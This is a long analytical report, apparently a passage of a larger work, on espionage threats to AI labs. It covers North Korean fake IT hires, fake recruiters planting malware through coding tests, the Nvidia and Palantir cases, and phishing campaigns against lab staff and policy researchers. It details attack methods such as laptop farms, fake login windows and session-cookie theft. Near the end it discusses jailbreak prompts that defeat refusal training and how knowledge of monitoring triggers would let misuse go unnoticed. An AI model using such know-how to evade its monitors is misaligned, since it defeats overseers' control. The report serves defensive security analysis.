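On 19 January, Zhenxing Wang put two remote-control programs on the first hire's laptop. Between then and 2 April, someone abroad used the laptop to download technical files from the company's servers. Some were marked as subject to ITAR, the American rules that restrict exports of military technology. The company fired the third hire on 3 April, and wages to the other two stopped at about the same time. Prosecutors have not publicly explained what alerted the company.

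The Wangs admitted to fraud and money-laundering conspiracies, not to stealing the files, and nobody has stood trial for the theft. The indictment doesn't describe what the files contained or whether they reached the North Korean government. Cleaning up cost the company about $106,200, more than it had paid the three hires in wages.

The first hire's stolen identity had already been used at a semiconductor distributor in Massachusetts, which paid wages under that name until late November 2023. Two weeks later, someone applied to Company C under the same name. Calling the distributor might not have exposed the fraud, since a reference could have confirmed that a man of that name had worked there as a software engineer.

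### How KnowBe4 caught its false hire

KnowBe4, an American company that trains firms' staff to recognise social engineering, hired a North Korean for its internal AI team in July 2024. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) gives the company's account. KnowBe4's recruiters held four video interviews and checked that the applicant matched his photograph, which was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check came back clear because he was using a real American's identity.

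KnowBe4's security staff caught the new engineer when he started using his company laptop. At 9:55 p.m. on 15 July, security software flagged suspicious activity on it, including an attempt to load malware. When the staff asked him about it, he said he was following a guide to fix his router. He said he couldn't take a call, and then he stopped answering. At about 10:20 p.m., they cut the laptop off from the company's network.

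KnowBe4 says that it lost no data, partly because new staff start with very restricted access. The company sells security training, which gives it a reason to say the incident ended well but also makes it unlikely to have invented the embarrassing part. It admits in a later white paper, *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere*, that "in some ways, we were lucky". I think it was very lucky, because the alert that caught the engineer would never have gone off if he had spent his first months writing decent code.

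Grimes (2025), in *KnowBe4 Interviews a Fake North Korean Employee*, reports that other applicants kept seeking remote jobs at KnowBe4 despite the publicity, apparently without looking up the company first.

### Wages or secrets?

Most of the evidence suggests that North Korean job applicants are seeking wages. The United Nations estimates that their scheme earns up to $600 million a year, according to Fortune (2025). In a case against 14 North Koreans, prosecutors alleged that superiors had ordered some workers to earn at least $10,000 a month, according to ITPro's *US charges 14 members of North Korean IT worker scam*. Some of the money goes to the arms industry. The security firm DTEX traced $1.97 million in payments between December 2025 and February 2026 through a North Korean defence company under sanctions, according to SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war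 effort, report finds* (2026).

The choice of employers also looks more like a search for salaries than for secrets. Chapman's scheme reached a carmaker, a television network and a luxury shop. The Wangs' group did look for jobs at defence contractors with security clearances, but it also worked for an online media company. The three hires at Company C could mean that someone had targeted the firm, or only that the group tried again after its first application worked.

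North Koreans who take jobs for the wages may still steal when they get the chance. The FBI has warned that some have taken company data and demanded money for it. Four North Koreans charged in Georgia allegedly stole cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000 from two employers that had come to trust them. A worker at an AI lab could likewise demand a ransom for unpublished research or sell it to a government with more use for it. His North Korean superiors could also change his instructions at any time.

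A North Korean hire who wants to keep collecting a salary may be hard to detect, because he has good reason to finish tasks on time and avoid files he doesn't need. Most insider-risk monitoring looks for signs of theft, and there may be none until he steals something.

### What AI tools change

By 2024, North Korean applicants were using AI to disguise their voices and change their appearance on calls, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). AI's larger effect may be on the work itself. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies. Some seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it.

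A technical interview used to be a fairly good obstacle to impostors, because it's hard to fake being an engineer for an hour. Now an applicant can read out a model's answers, and if he is hired, the model can do much of the job. Catching a candidate using AI is weak evidence of fraud, since honest engineers use it routinely. Interviewers could learn more by asking about events the model has no information about, such as an argument with a former colleague over a design, and then checking the answer with that colleague.

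It is hard to tell how many applicants are fake. North Texas e-News' *Before you hire 'Dave from Plano'* (2026), a press release from a background-screening company, cites a Fortune investigation of applications for remote IT jobs in the US. The share with warning signs associated with North Korean schemes rose from 11% in the third quarter of 2024 to 44% a year later, and the latest estimate is 47%. Honest applicants can also show these signs, so the figures don't establish how many applicants are North Korean. The share barely rose after the first year, so the figures don't show that the problem keeps accelerating.

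### Which checks would have worked?

An in-person identity check would have been a serious obstacle at Company C, because the workers were abroad and could not have come to the office. They would have had to send a stand-in, and an interviewer who had spent an hour on video with the applicant would have had a good chance of noticing the switch. Flying applicants in for such a check would be a trivial expense when hiring for an AI lab.

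An in-person passport check fails if a real American has lent his name to a North Korean worker. In cases the Justice Department announced in November 2025, three Americans admitted to doing this, and two of them took employers' drug tests in person. Each could have shown a genuine passport at the front desk, gone home and let someone else do the job. To catch such a hire, a lab would need to see him regularly and talk to him about his work. Regular office days would allow this without any special procedure, so a lab's remote contractors and suppliers are probably more exposed than its researchers.

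The simplest check on laptops is to compare the delivery address with the hire's stated home address. All three of Company C's laptops went to states where the hires did not claim to live, and the third hire also showed a licence from a state other than the one he gave as his home. People move house, so a mismatch should lead to a phone call, not an automatic rejection. Handing over the laptop at the office is a stronger check, but a helper could still collect it and take it to a laptop farm.

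Companies therefore also have to check laptops for remote control after shipping them. Software scans would have found the remote-control programs on the first two hires' machines. With the third, Kejia Wang told the helper not to install any at first, and later had the helper connect a device that relays the screen and keyboard over the internet. Software scans can miss such a device. Checking whether a login comes from abroad doesn't help either, because the laptop is in America.

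Restricting a new hire's access worked at KnowBe4, and it might have protected the files at Company C, where the downloads took place within three months of the first hire. It would have helped much less in the Georgia case. According to that indictment, one worker stole from his employer about nine months after being hired and another after about fifteen months, once their employers had given them projects involving cryptocurrency. Any probation period would have ended long before. A lab should widen access when a task requires it, and verify the person's identity again before giving them access to anything whose loss would cause serious harm.

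Referrals deserve less trust than they usually get. One of the alleged thieves in the Georgia case recommended "Peter Xiao," another member of the team, to his employer, which hired Xiao.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its stock-market filing, dates from 26 October, but Constantin quotes the passage on false applicants from an amended version. Its words "have been" are stronger than a warning that such people might apply. American securities law discourages companies from presenting past events as mere possibilities, so the wording probably reflects real attempts.

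The passage reveals little about how serious the cases were. Anthropic did not name North Korea in it or disclose whether any of the applicants got a job. Anthropic could have written the same sentence whether a recruiter had rejected an obvious fake applicant or a security team had found one on the payroll.

Anthropic also warns that states and competitors could put pressure on existing staff. These employees would pass every check above, because they are who they claim to be and the pressure begins after they join. Long-term vetting may or may not find them. North Korea's fake recruiters also target existing staff, but through deception rather than pressure.

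### When the recruiter is fake

In 2020 the Israeli security firm ClearSky described Operation Dream Job, in which North Korean hackers posed as recruiters for companies such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin and contacted defence and aerospace workers, often on LinkedIn. After some friendly conversation, they sent a document about the job that installed malware when opened. The campaign is still running. In October 2025 the security firm ESET reported attacks on three European defence companies, some involved in making drones, and judged that the hackers wanted designs and manufacturing know-how.

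The Contagious Interview campaign, which the security firm Palo Alto Networks named in 2023, targets software developers. The attackers pose as an employer and set a coding test that requires the candidate to download and run files containing malware. A request to run a stranger's code would usually be a warning sign, but candidates expect one in a coding test.

In 2022 hackers stole about $620 million in cryptocurrency from the network behind the online game Axie Infinity. The FBI blamed North Korea. The news site The Block reported that the hackers got in through a senior engineer at the game's developer, who went through several rounds of interviews for a fake job and then opened the offer letter. The theft was worth more than the highest United Nations estimate of what all of North Korea's false employees earn in a year.

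The FBI described a similar approach behind the theft of $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in May 2024. A supposed recruiter on LinkedIn sent a coding test to an employee of Ginco, a company that made software for managing cryptocurrency. The employee copied the code to his personal page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the hackers compromised him. They later impersonated him to get into Ginco's internal messages, and probably used that access to alter a transaction requested by a DMM employee, though the fake recruiter had never contacted DMM's staff.

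AI companies are among the newer targets. In January 2026 the security firm Recorded Future linked Contagious Interview to more than 3,000 internet addresses of likely targets and to 20 organisations that may have been victims, in AI, cryptocurrency, finance and other fields. It also found that some candidates had probably run the test code on their employers' computers. The firm sells intelligence about such threats and says only that the 20 organisations may have been victims, so its figures are better evidence of whom the hackers target than of how often they succeed.

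AI engineers are easy to approach this way because real recruiters and employers constantly send them messages and coding tests. Requiring staff to report every recruiter would fail, as it would have at OpenAI, because job hunters keep quiet. It would be better to leave the job hunt private and ban running outside code on work computers and any device logged in to work accounts. A lab can enforce much of this ban by letting work laptops run unfamiliar code only in an isolated environment with no access to internal systems.

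Some people will break the rule anyway. An engineer who realises that the test was fake has to choose between warning the lab and hiding his job search. If he expects to be punished for the search, he may delay or say nothing, and the hackers will keep their access in the meantime. Labs should promise in advance that security staff will not tell his manager why he was running the code.

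## The Nvidia affair and the Palantir stalking charge, 2026

Two cases from autumn 2026 concern technology workers' private lives, whereas fake recruiters approach them through their careers. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, admitted to an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials reportedly believe to be a Chinese agent. Prosecutors then charged a Russian with following employees of a defence software company, which the press has identified as Palantir. No court has ruled on the allegations in either case.

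### The Nvidia case

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out access to Nvidia's AI chips. In late October the New York Times reported that the US government was investigating allegations that she had passed information to China. In an interview on 29 October, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, called the dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual". He said that his contact with Alice Huang was related to Megaspeed and that the US government had not told him of its suspicions, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026).

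Ten days later he admitted the affair, as Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. By then the New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed the MSS had recruited Alice Huang. Her alleged task was to learn about Nvidia's most advanced hardware and build a relationship with Jensen Huang that could eventually help Beijing get restricted chips, according to *Beyond Nvidia* (2026). Press reports claim that surveillance showed her feeding information to Beijing. China denies any espionage, and *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly proven the allegations.

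Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Restores Jensen Huang as CEO as Investigation Continues* (2026). The board's chair said it did not intend to bring him back, but on 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia said that, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, the board was confident his return posed "no national security risk". President Trump said much the same. The investigation continues, and the Republican leaders of three House committees have asked Huang to explain his dealings with the businesswoman, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to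 Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026).

None of these reassurances establishes what happened. The board gave its first view when its investigation had barely begun, and its second was about the risk of having him back. The board also had a strong reason to want him back. *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026) reports the jump in the company's shares when he returned. The officials' belief is just as hard to check, because outsiders cannot examine the surveillance behind it.

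### What a chief executive can give away

If the reports about Alice Huang's task are right, the operation could have succeeded without obtaining any secrets, because part of the aim was to get chips. A chief executive can help with that by vouching for a customer, or by not asking where its chips end up.

No public evidence shows that Jensen Huang did Megaspeed any such favour. He said Nvidia had counted every chip Megaspeed deployed. But *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US government has since blacklisted Megaspeed, which now needs a special licence to do business in the United States, and that Alice Huang is suspected of helping to divert chips to China through it. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) describes questions about whether Megaspeed is a front for the Chinese government.

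The head of an AI lab can grant similar favours, such as early access to a model or a place in a data-centre deal. Download logs and restricted folders don't protect decisions about who gets these favours.

### Warning the boss

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time security staff raise concerns, an executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". Rank makes this worse, because a chief executive's security staff work for the person they would have to restrain. If the target is an engineer, a manager can take away their access while someone checks the worrying contact. Chief executives also meet foreign customers as part of their job, so the early contacts look like normal work.

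In the Nvidia case, it isn't even clear that anyone gave a warning. Ma writes that the US intelligence community raised alarms about the relationship while Jensen Huang kept his access to Trump and senior officials. Huang said in October that the government hadn't told him. Both could be true if the alarms stayed inside the government. Investigators have good reason to keep quiet, because a man who trusts the suspect may ask her whether the suspicion is true, but he becomes less likely to believe them the longer they wait.

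O'Neill recommends giving other people a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. Nvidia has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee national security risks and is looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee. A worried assistant or bodyguard can therefore report concerns outside the chief executive's office. This will help only if the directors are willing to act against a chief executive whose return sent the shares up 30%.

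A lab could also set disclosure rules in advance, since people accept them more easily before they are in a relationship the rules would cover. Executives would agree to tell an outside lawyer about any close relationship with someone at a customer, supplier or foreign state body, and to stay out of decisions about that organisation while the lawyer checks. Some would still break the rules, because an affair gives them reasons to lie that have nothing to do with spying. Requiring the lawyer to keep the matter confidential removes some of those reasons.

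### The Palantir charge

Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, entered the United States illegally from Mexico in June or July 2026, according to an affidavit by FBI agent Winston Wong. *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* (Quinn, 2026) reports that unidentified people had recruited him on Telegram. Prosecutors describe the target only as a large technology and defence company whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

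Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, gives the fullest account of the allegations. D'iu allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens at two cafés near Palantir's offices in Palo Alto. He carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from nearby employees. The handlers sent him profiles of employees, including one executive, with their home addresses, relatives, careers and "strengths and weaknesses". He knocked on doors dressed as a food delivery driver to check who lived there. The FBI also found a notebook with ten addresses, at least five of them employees' homes, according to h.ua's *США висунули чотири обвинувачення росіянину Ігорю Д’ю у шпигунстві проти Palantir* (2026).

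On 3 September he allegedly followed a company employee for nearly 30 miles from the office towards San Francisco, running a red light as she tried to lose him. She called 911 and drove to a police patrol car.

Officials describe the purpose in two ways. Wong writes that D'iu was gathering information for Russia. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian called the activity an operation to "target and harass" employees because their company had helped Ukraine, as Miller (2026) reports in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. The profiles fit the first description better, because frightening someone doesn't require a list of their strengths. The victim could hardly have missed the car chase, which fits either harassment or incompetent surveillance.

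A grand jury indicted D'iu on 17 November for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiring to do so, interstate stalking and identity-document fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026). The stalking law covers surveillance only when the person doing it intends to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, so D'iu's lawyers could argue that he only wanted to learn where she lived. For the foreign-agent charges, prosecutors have to connect the people on Telegram to the Russian government. D'iu told investigators that his handlers had said he was working for "the Motherland", but this is stronger evidence of what he believed than of who they were.

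He pleaded not guilty on 24 November and remains in custody, with the next hearing on 17 December, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026). He faces up to 21 years in prison if convicted on every count. The Russian state-owned agency also cites a Bloomberg report that no confidential Palantir information leaked. The court filings don't say whether his equipment collected anything.

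### What watching a home is good for

Addresses and family details bought or found online are often out of date, and someone at the door can correct them. Several evenings in a car parked outside the house will then show when it is empty, where the employee goes alone with a laptop, and who visits. This surveillance is the assessing stage of recruitment that Burkett describes. An employee who has coffee with a rival's recruiter every week may be unhappy at work. One who spends every Saturday at the same climbing gym is easy to approach there in what looks like a chance meeting, and the approach can be made by someone far more charming than the person who followed them.

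A home is also an easier target than an office because it has personal devices and a family but no guards. Attackers can use relatives to pressure an employee as well as to get information. There is no public evidence that D'iu's handlers went on to take any of these steps.

The people who do this work can be cheap to hire. D'iu received three payments of $15,000, according to Martin. The FBI counts him among the "disposable agents" that Russian intelligence increasingly uses, and Wong's affidavit compares him to a Mexican citizen who went to Miami in 2020 to note a car's licence plate and parking place for someone he took to be a Russian official. D'iu's arrest may do little to deter whoever sent him, because they lost only a man they had found on Telegram, whereas the MSS lost an officer when Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun.

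D'iu was also bad at the job. He rented the car with his own driving licence and searched for employees' addresses from accounts in his own name. When police contacted him about the pursuit, he said he had wanted to ask the woman on a date. His handlers then told him to leave California, but he came back several weeks later.

Palantir's cameras had recorded his rented Lexus outside the office on the days before the pursuit, and possibly two other attempts to follow employees. As at OpenAI, the footage was useful only once somebody knew what to look for. Police hear about men following women far more often than about spies, and they would not normally connect three incidents involving one employer. The employer can connect them if staff who are followed tell its security team as well as the police. Somebody should check the footage the same day.

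### Are romantic approaches widespread?

In October 2025 The Times of London reported that Chinese and Russian women were seducing Silicon Valley workers to get their secrets, and many other outlets repeated the story. The article's evidence did not fully support its headline. The table lists its two main examples alongside cases in which the target is named.

| Case or claim | Who vouches for it | Target |
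|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, 2026 | He admitted the affair. Her alleged work for the MSS rests on US officials quoted in the press | Chief executive of a chip designer |
| David Slater, 2025 | His guilty plea | US Air Force employee who sent secrets to a supposed Ukrainian woman on a dating site |
| Christine Fang, 2020 | Officials who spoke to Axios | American politicians, including two mayors with whom she had relationships |
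| Benjamin Bishop, 2014 | His guilty plea | Defence contractor in Hawaii who gave secrets to his Chinese girlfriend |
| A surge of LinkedIn requests from attractive Chinese women, 2025 | James Mulvenon, a consultant who advises companies on risks in China | Mulvenon himself |
| A Russian woman who married an American aerospace colleague, 2025 | An unnamed former counterintelligence official | Unnamed |

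Only the first case involves a named person at a technology company, and outsiders cannot check its most important fact. The guilty pleas show that people give secrets to lovers, though neither case publicly established that the lover worked for an intelligence service. D'iu's remark about a date was an excuse for a car chase and shouldn't count as a seventh example.

Mulvenon's LinkedIn requests may instead have come from investment fraudsters, who use the same flattering profiles to contact enormous numbers of people and would have a China consultant on many of their lists. But few people would tell their employer or a reporter that a lover had turned out to be a spy, so the public cases surely understate the total. The evidence supports the claim that such approaches happen, but not that they are widespread.

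Blackmail is probably not the main risk either. Among the recent spies Herbig studied, coercion was far rarer than a wish to please or help someone, so warning lab staff only about compromising photographs would leave out the more common danger.

### What the labs teach

OpenAI covers sexual entrapment in its security briefings, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal. In one historical example, Russian operatives sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, and later sent other women and men, to test whether the diplomats could be entrapped. The article also says workers at top labs have to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards so cleaners cannot read them. Training covers the risk of wearing company clothing, too. The Korea Daily misnames the engineer in OpenAI's recorder case, so its details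 deserve some caution.

Basic precautions are probably the most useful. A privacy screen makes a laptop harder to photograph in a café, even if its owner doesn't notice someone trying, and a plain jumper makes the owner harder to pick out. Neither would stop Wi-Fi equipment like D'iu's, so the lab has to control how its laptops connect.

Recognising a false friend is much harder. O'Neill's warning signs are a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. An ambitious customer may also ask such questions and request such meetings, and almost any affair involves secrecy. The questions about work are the best sign, since a new partner may well ask whether someone had a bad day but has little use for the results of a training run. Teaching staff to watch for such behaviour is also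 fairer than teaching them to watch for a type of person, which would mostly lead men to distrust Chinese and Russian women they work with.

No lab appears to have published evidence that this training works. A security team can check how many screens it can read in the cafés near the office, but it has no good way to test whether an engineer would notice that a romantic partner was a spy. It could count how many odd contacts staff report, and how early, but the results would be hard to interpret. If reports rise after a briefing, staff may have become better at noticing spies, or only more nervous about dating.

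## Phishing of AI lab staff and AI policy researchers, 2024–2026

Two hacking groups that security researchers link to China have sent phishing emails to selected AI lab staff and policy experts rather than to whole staff directories. In May 2024, SweetSpecter emailed a few OpenAI employees. In 2026, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and other well-connected people to approach experts on AI policy. Each campaign seems to have had fewer than ten targets, and there is no public evidence that either group got what it wanted.

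### A ChatGPT user with a problem

SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and sent an email with an attachment called "some problems.zip". Opening the file inside would have displayed a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages. In the background, the file would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets someone else control the computer, take screenshots and copy data, according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024).

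The lure suited its targets because a conscientious employee would want to see an error reported in the product. The security firm Proofpoint described the campaign in May 2024 without naming OpenAI, and noted that the sender wanted to be connected with "technical personnel". The hackers may have hoped that the first recipient would forward the message, because an engineer is more likely to open a file from a colleague.

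OpenAI's filters stopped SweetSpecter's messages to work accounts, but SweetSpecter also wrote to personal accounts. OpenAI has not said what happened to those messages, except that the attempts failed. The company learned of the campaign from an outside security team and then contacted the employees it believed were targets. Without that tip, OpenAI might have taken the blocked emails for ordinary spam and not known whom to warn.

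The hackers also used ChatGPT. OpenAI found a cluster of accounts on the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign. Their users had asked what themes would interest government employees, what to name an attachment so that it wouldn't be blocked, and how to reword a job-recruitment message, a type of bait used by North Korea's fake recruiters. OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that its models had given the hackers nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere. That conclusion is believable because the questions were so basic, though OpenAI has an interest in reaching it.

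Proofpoint inferred from the email and the choice of recipients that the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, but it could not tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. Its evidence for a Chinese connection was even weaker, consisting only of language traces in the SugarGh0st malware that pointed to Chinese-speaking operators. Cisco Talos, the security research group that first reported those traces, later cited the campaign as a sign of SugarGh0st's "wider adoption", and if several groups use the malware, its presence on a computer doesn't show which of them was responsible.

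OpenAI also called SweetSpecter a suspected China-based group, relying on an unnamed source. OpenAI got its copy of the phishing email from Proofpoint, so the two companies' reports may not be independent.

Proofpoint noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report, on 8 May 2024, that the US government was working to limit Chinese access to generative AI. Most of the malicious files in Proofpoint's records appeared that same day, so the article itself is unlikely to have prompted the campaign, although the policy behind it might have.

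### Borrowed names

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) first made TA419 public on 1 October 2026. Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026) reports that since at least April 2025 the group has tried to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

In February 2026, TA419 emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). People were arguing fiercely about the military's use of Claude at the time, so an analyst could easily believe that Anthropic wanted an outside opinion, and might be flattered to be asked.

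From 8 July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former second-in-command at the White House's science and technology office, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who specialises in foreign policy. (*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) calls her Caroline, but the fuller accounts agree on Heidi.) One target was Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a centre on media and technology at the University of Pennsylvania. Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who received suspicious emails early on, which she presumably knew because someone had checked with her. Impersonating a real person is risky in a field this small, because many of the targets know that person and can ask whether the email is real.

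The method is old. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* describes a different Chinese-linked group, TA415, that posed in July and August 2025 as John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The group also sent invitations to a supposed closed-door briefing on Taiwan. According to *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair*, from the law firm Paul Hastings, Iranian hackers pose as journalists or scholars, sometimes inventing several people who take part in the same conversation, and a North Korean group poses as reporters seeking comment.

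Phishers now use the names of AI companies as bait well outside policy circles. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* reported on phishing campaigns that advertised fake events to steal corporate Microsoft and Google logins. Ordinary criminals want such logins as much as spies do, so the campaigns are better evidence that the companies' names attract people than that another government is seeking AI secrets.

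### From an invitation to a stolen login

TA419's first email in July contained no dangerous links or attachments for a filter to detect. It invited the recipient to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls. People in this field receive genuine invitations of both kinds.

If the recipient replied, the group sent a shortened link to more information. The link led through several redirects to what looked like a Microsoft OneDrive folder of relevant documents. Clicking on one of them opened a Microsoft login window.

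Markovic explains that the window was a fake the hackers had drawn inside the web page. Its address bar could display any address, so checking it would not have exposed the fake, but trying to drag the window outside the page would have, because a drawn window cannot move beyond it. The hackers' system immediately relayed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft, which accepted the login because the password and one-time code were correct. Microsoft then issued a session cookie, a small file that its servers use to recognize a user who has already logged in. The hackers' system was built to keep a copy of the cookie and to accept the "Keep me signed in" option so that the copy would work for longer.

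One-time codes, which many organisations still rely on against stolen passwords, therefore offer little protection here. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which, like hardware security keys, work only on the genuine website. It also advises TA419's likely targets to confirm unexpected approaches through a separate channel, Mascellino reports. This means contacting Parker at an address or number the recipient already had, because a reply to the email would go to the hackers.

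SweetSpecter put its malicious file in the first message, where OpenAI's filters caught it. TA419's opening email would probably have passed the same filters. OpenAI's success in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who waits until a later message to send anything malicious.

### How firm is the link to China?

Proofpoint linked TA419 to China based on the group's malware, servers and targets, according to Stan. The targets alone are weak evidence, because almost any government would like to know where American AI policy is heading. Servers can be much stronger evidence if they were also used in operations that somebody has already traced. Proofpoint published technical details that other firms can compare with their own records, but TA419 makes this harder by routing its traffic through Cloudflare, which hides where a website is hosted.

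Even a firm link between TA419 and China would not show who ordered the phishing. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes a similar China-linked operation that appears only to break into email accounts, and suggests that it may therefore work under contract. If TA419 also works under contract, the people who write its phishing emails may not know who reads the emails it steals.

Proofpoint describes the hackers as "China-aligned", though some headlines called them Chinese spies. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, points out that Proofpoint stopped short of tying the phishing to the government in Beijing. Chinese officials regularly deny that their country spies through hacking, and accuse the United States of doing so. These denials are weak evidence either way, because a government that denies every accusation would also deny a true one.

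Otto also notes that Proofpoint named no victims and did not disclose whether TA419 got into any accounts. The firm sells email protection, so it has less reason to publicise cases where protection failed.

### What safety research is worth to a spy

Stan reports that Proofpoint concluded from the small, specialised group of targets that TA419 was more interested in how America makes policy than in stealing technology. A think tank account would serve that purpose well, because staff share drafts, private opinions and gossip about what officials will do next by email.

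Unpublished safety test results could help a foreign government guess what AI rules are coming. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model want to know how dangerous it is, and some of the best evidence is in results that the lab has shown only to a few people inside and outside government.

No public evidence shows that SweetSpecter or TA419 stole safety research, that Linwei Ding took any from Google, or that the recordings allegedly made at OpenAI contain any, although prosecutors have described few of those recordings in detail. This lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen safety research, because trade-secret law fits such research poorly, giving prosecutors little reason to mention it in an indictment, and a lab might not notice that someone had read a report they were allowed to open.

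Unpublished results on dangerous capabilities would be an obvious target. Labs test whether a new model can help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon. Until the model is released, a foreign government could learn from the results what an American lab, and perhaps the American military, will soon be able to do. After release, that government can run its own tests, so the scores lose most of their value within months. The transcripts stay valuable for longer because they contain any working attacks the model found during testing.

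Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests and employ people to find prompts that bypass this training. An intelligence service that obtained one of these prompts could use a lab's best public model for forbidden work without stealing any weights. It would have to act quickly, because the lab is trying to fix the same weakness.

Details of a lab's monitoring would help anyone trying to misuse a model unnoticed. OpenAI found SweetSpecter's ChatGPT accounts because they shared infrastructure with the phishing campaign, a trace it disclosed when it published the case. A group that knew which traces OpenAI compares could keep its accounts separate from its other work. Knowing which downloads trigger an alert would be just as useful to an insider.

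The most valuable findings may have little to do with AI safety. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their models had helped find in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

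Intelligence services store intercepted messages that they can't yet read, so a serious weakness in a widely used encryption system could let them read years of old traffic as well as new. Few secrets about AI would be as valuable to a spy. An employee who revealed only the system's name would show foreign mathematicians where to look for the weakness with their AI models.

### What to publish and what to hold back

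One argument for publishing safety research is that stealing it often does no harm. If a foreign lab copies a method that makes models more honest, its models become more honest, which is good for everyone. This isn't true of weights or chip designs. Models from different labs also tend to share faults, so a lab that doesn't disclose a fault leaves its competitors' users exposed to it.

Secrecy also makes it easy to hide bad news. A lab that finds its new model alarmingly good at evading supervision has a commercial reason to call the result too sensitive to release, and outsiders can't tell whether the real motive is security or embarrassment. Some staff who know the motive may object strongly enough to leak the result. A researcher who believes a lab is concealing a danger could find leaking easier to justify than Theodore Hall did. Labelling results secret to protect them from spies might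 therefore make some of them more likely to leak.

Security engineers have another objection to secrecy. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a monitoring system is poor if it works only while nobody understands it.

But a monitoring system usually has no key. It works partly because the people or models it monitors can't tell exactly what triggers it. Tax authorities publish the tax rules but not how they choose whom to audit, and hardly anyone thinks publishing that would make audits work better. Similarly, a lab can publish how much of its models' activity it monitors and how often testers evade the monitors, without publishing the triggers.

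Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how long a secret will last and whether anyone can fix the problem in that time. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, which, if true, means secrecy can only delay their spread.

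Delaying publication is worthwhile when a repair is under way. A lab may need days or weeks to fix a safeguard that a trick gets around, and can then publish the trick so that others can check their own models. Replacing a weak cryptographic system can take years because many products use it. The people who maintain those products need to know early, so many more people could leak the weakness. For dangerous-capability tests, there may be nothing to repair, but the conclusion can usually be published immediately while the transcripts stay private. Keeping the test questions private also stops developers from training models on them, which would make the scores meaningless.

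Labs could put an expiry date on each restriction, so that somebody has to argue for extending it. They could also let an outsider read the full version of anything they publish with redactions. Readers of Anthropic's redacted risk report can see that something is missing, but they have to trust the company about why. An outside reader could confirm that the missing parts would help an attacker and don't contradict the rest.

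### Evaluators, think tanks and universities

Each outsider who can read a lab's confidential material is another potential phishing target. An evaluator such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, may work with several competing labs. An attacker who got into one evaluator's account might find confidential results from all of them, a collection that no single lab's systems would contain.

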